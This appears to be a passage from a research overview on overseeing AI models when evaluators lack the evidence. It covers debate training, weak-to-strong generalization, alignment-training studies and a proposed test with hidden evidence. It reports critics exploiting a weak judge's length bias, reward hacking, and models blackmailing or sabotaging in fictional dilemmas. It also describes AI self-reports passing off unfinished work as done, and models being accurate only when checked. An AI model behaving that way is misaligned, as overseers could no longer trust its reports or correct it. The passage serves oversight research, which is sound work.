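2. As the critic, it reads the solution and argues against it or, under one version of the instructions, confirms it if it is right.
3. A weaker model judges eight times whether the solver's final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight judgments accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

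Training adjusts the model in both roles but not the judge. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results and to train a third model for comparison.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on known answers, a gain of only two percentage points. It was more useful later in training, when it kept accuracy close to its peak. Without it, the judge kept approving more solutions while fewer of them were right. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment is much safer.

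The judge could see every problem throughout, but access to the evidence didn't prevent the reward hacking. A more skilled critic with the same evidence prevented it, at least while the experiment ran.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, though a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle error to a judge that couldn't find it alone. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

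## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones

Debate is meant to help a judge decide hard cases. Developers could instead train a model only on tasks where people have the evidence and can judge its work well, and hope it behaves the same way on other tasks.

### What would have to carry over

Suppose developers train a model to summarise bridge inspection reports, and the evaluators have each report and enough time and knowledge to check every claim. A company then uses the model on confidential reports that its evaluators can't open. The training would have to carry over in several ways:

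- The model has to read a new table of displacement readings as accurately as the ones in training.
- If a page is too blurred to read, the model has to admit it, even if that makes the answer less convincing to an evaluator without the page.
- If the report contains a surprising or unwelcome finding, the model has to include it, even though nobody would notice if it didn't.

A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. For example, it could read the table perfectly but leave out the reading that matters.

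### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a related problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human evaluator. They trained the small model (the teacher) on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct answers to set a ceiling for the student's performance.

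```
gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)
```

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
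| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when the teacher was closer to the student in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always beat their teachers. Also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, improved the language results. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students gained least at predicting human preferences, shown in the last row of the table. That result matters most for oversight because reward models perform this task.

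Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues could tell because, in many cases, students agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 70% of the time, at least 10% of the student's answers must repeat an error. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, likewise traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and to fitting the student too closely to the teacher's labels.

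Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may understate how serious copying will become. Future models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. For the confidential report, such a model might learn to write what a sensible person who had never seen the report would expect it to contain.

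### Easy examples and hard tests

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used correct labels but varied how hard the questions were. They gave open models such as Llama 2 easy questions with answers, either as about ten examples in the prompt or through a small amount of training, and then tested them on hard ones. They defined "hard" in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Their measure compares the result with using hard examples:

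```
gap recovered = (easy examples − no examples) ÷ (hard examples − no examples)
```

Easy examples usually recovered 70 to 100% of the gap. The share fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science and mathematics questions, one method recovered 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

These percentages can describe small gains. If a model scores 50% with no examples and 54% with hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap improves its score by three percentage points. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles raised models' average scores but didn't improve their scores on hard puzzles.

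Training on easy examples can work better than training on hard ones, because people label easy examples more accurately. In one test, Hase and colleagues found that easy examples worked better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples instead prompt the model to use knowledge it already has, though they couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before. This is encouraging for the bridge report, because a model that can already read the table may need only a few examples to report it accurately. It's less clear that this would still work when nobody can check the table.

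*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tried to transfer the ability to judge solutions, rather than produce them, from easier problems to harder ones. It trained reward models on easier problems to judge either each step of a solution or only the final answer. The reward models then picked the best of several solutions to harder problems, or supplied the reward for training a model on those problems.

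This approach might help with confidential records, because a company might let a reward model read documents that its human evaluators aren't allowed to see. But nobody could check the reward model's verdicts on those documents, so its ability to judge would also have to carry over from documents people can check.

These three projects varied the difficulty of the questions or the quality of the labels. None of them hid evidence from whoever supplied the labels, so they are only indirect evidence about information gaps. Training a reward model on judgments of text and applying it to images would show whether the skill of judging carries over to another kind of input. The reward model that Gunjal and colleagues trained on one model's image descriptions also improved other models' descriptions, but it always had the image. To test whether a model's behaviour depends on being checked, researchers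 would have to train it on sources that evaluators can see and test it on sources they can't.

### Alignment training in 2026

Alignment training aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Recent tests of how far good behaviour carries over to new situations have had mixed results.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training.

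| Training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | About 1% |

The last kind of training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the training in the row above, and its examples were much less like the test. It also gave better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test.

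Kutasov and colleagues also give a real example of training that didn't carry over. Anthropic had used almost only ordinary chats to train the Claude 4 models to behave well. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chatting, but not for models that act on their own with tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training chats made the models improve faster on the dilemmas, even though the chats never required using the tools. This suggests that fairly superficial features of the training examples can affect how far good behaviour carries over. Whether a document is attached to the evaluator's message could be another.

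Before a model's final stages of training, developers sometimes train it on documents about how AIs behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an early test of this. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, however, the benefits of documents about Claude's principles lasted through later training. The two teams used different models, documents and tests, and any of these could explain the difference.

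Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. The examples that people check therefore don't fully determine what a model learns from them.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgment from a team at Anthropic rather than the result of one experiment. It is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carried over well but the most obvious one, training on examples like the test, did not.

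The most consistent success comes from problems that researchers can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But the researchers chose these failures partly because public benchmarks could measure them. They contrast these failures with tasks where flawed human judgment lets errors pass. Answering questions about a report that the evaluator can't open is much closer to those tasks.

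### Accurate only when someone can check

A model trained on shared reports could learn to always report what the evidence shows, or to do so only when the evaluator has the evidence and otherwise write whatever sounds plausible. If evaluators can check everything during training, both habits produce the same answers and earn the same reward.

The first habit is simpler, since the model doesn't have to work out what the evaluator can see, and that is a reason for some optimism. But real training may also include tasks that evaluators can't check. Suppose these make up 10% of the total, and evaluators accept answers at the following rates (the numbers are invented):

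| Habit | Evaluator has the report | Evaluator doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report what the evidence shows | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Do so only when the evaluator can check | 90% | 85% | 89.5% |

Even a few unchecked tasks favour the second habit, because true findings sometimes sound less plausible than invented ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages exploitation, as a reward for plausible answers does.

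The model might learn to be careful with files attached to a message and less careful with files it retrieves from a database, even without a concept of being checked.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem with the reports AIs write about their own work. Some reports convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was done, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. This shows that a model's report can make its work look better than it is, but not that the model is more honest when it expects someone to check.

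### A test with hidden but recorded evidence

Researchers could test for the second habit by hiding the evidence from the evaluator but keeping a copy:

1. Choose documents, images and agents' logs, and have people with plenty of time and the necessary knowledge settle the correct answers in advance.
2. Give the model each item in two separate sessions. In one, the evaluator attaches the item to the request. In the other, the model retrieves it from a database that the evaluator can't open.
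3. Store exactly what the model received, including the reduced version of an image if software shrank it.
4. Later, have other people check the answers against the stored evidence without knowing which session each came from.

In some items, the most plausible answer should be wrong, since a model could otherwise do well by guessing. Some should be unreadable, to test whether the model admits it can't read them. Others should contain a finding the model might leave out, such as a record of its own mistake.

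Running the test before and after training on shared evidence would show how much of the improvement carried over. Suppose these are the shares of answers with an unsupported claim (again invented):

| | Evaluator has the evidence | Evaluator doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 12% |
| After training | 4% | 10% |

```
share carried over = (12 − 10) ÷ (12 − 4) = 25%
```

Developers who tested only with shared evidence would see errors fall by two-thirds and might reasonably call the training a success. If errors had stayed at 12% in both columns, the model would probably lack the skill to read the evidence.

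An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 4% versus 10% would require about 280 independent answers of each kind. Detecting 4% versus 5% would require about 6,700 of each, so a small difference could easily go unnoticed.

The model might also infer that someone is recording the evidence and work more carefully than usual. Lindsey notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may not reveal this inference or the extra care. Developers could reduce this problem by using real tasks. They could store the evidence for all of them, share it with the evaluator for a random half, and later check a sample from each half.

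They would also need to keep the test separate from training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in their test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but did not improve the results of other audits. A model trained on this test might learn to be careful only with the test database.

The test works only if someone can eventually open the evidence and understand it. A company could let one cleared engineer check a sample of its confidential reports, but storing a copy of a table won't help if nobody can interpret it. Hase and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their results may not apply to questions that people can't label reliably with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific problems.
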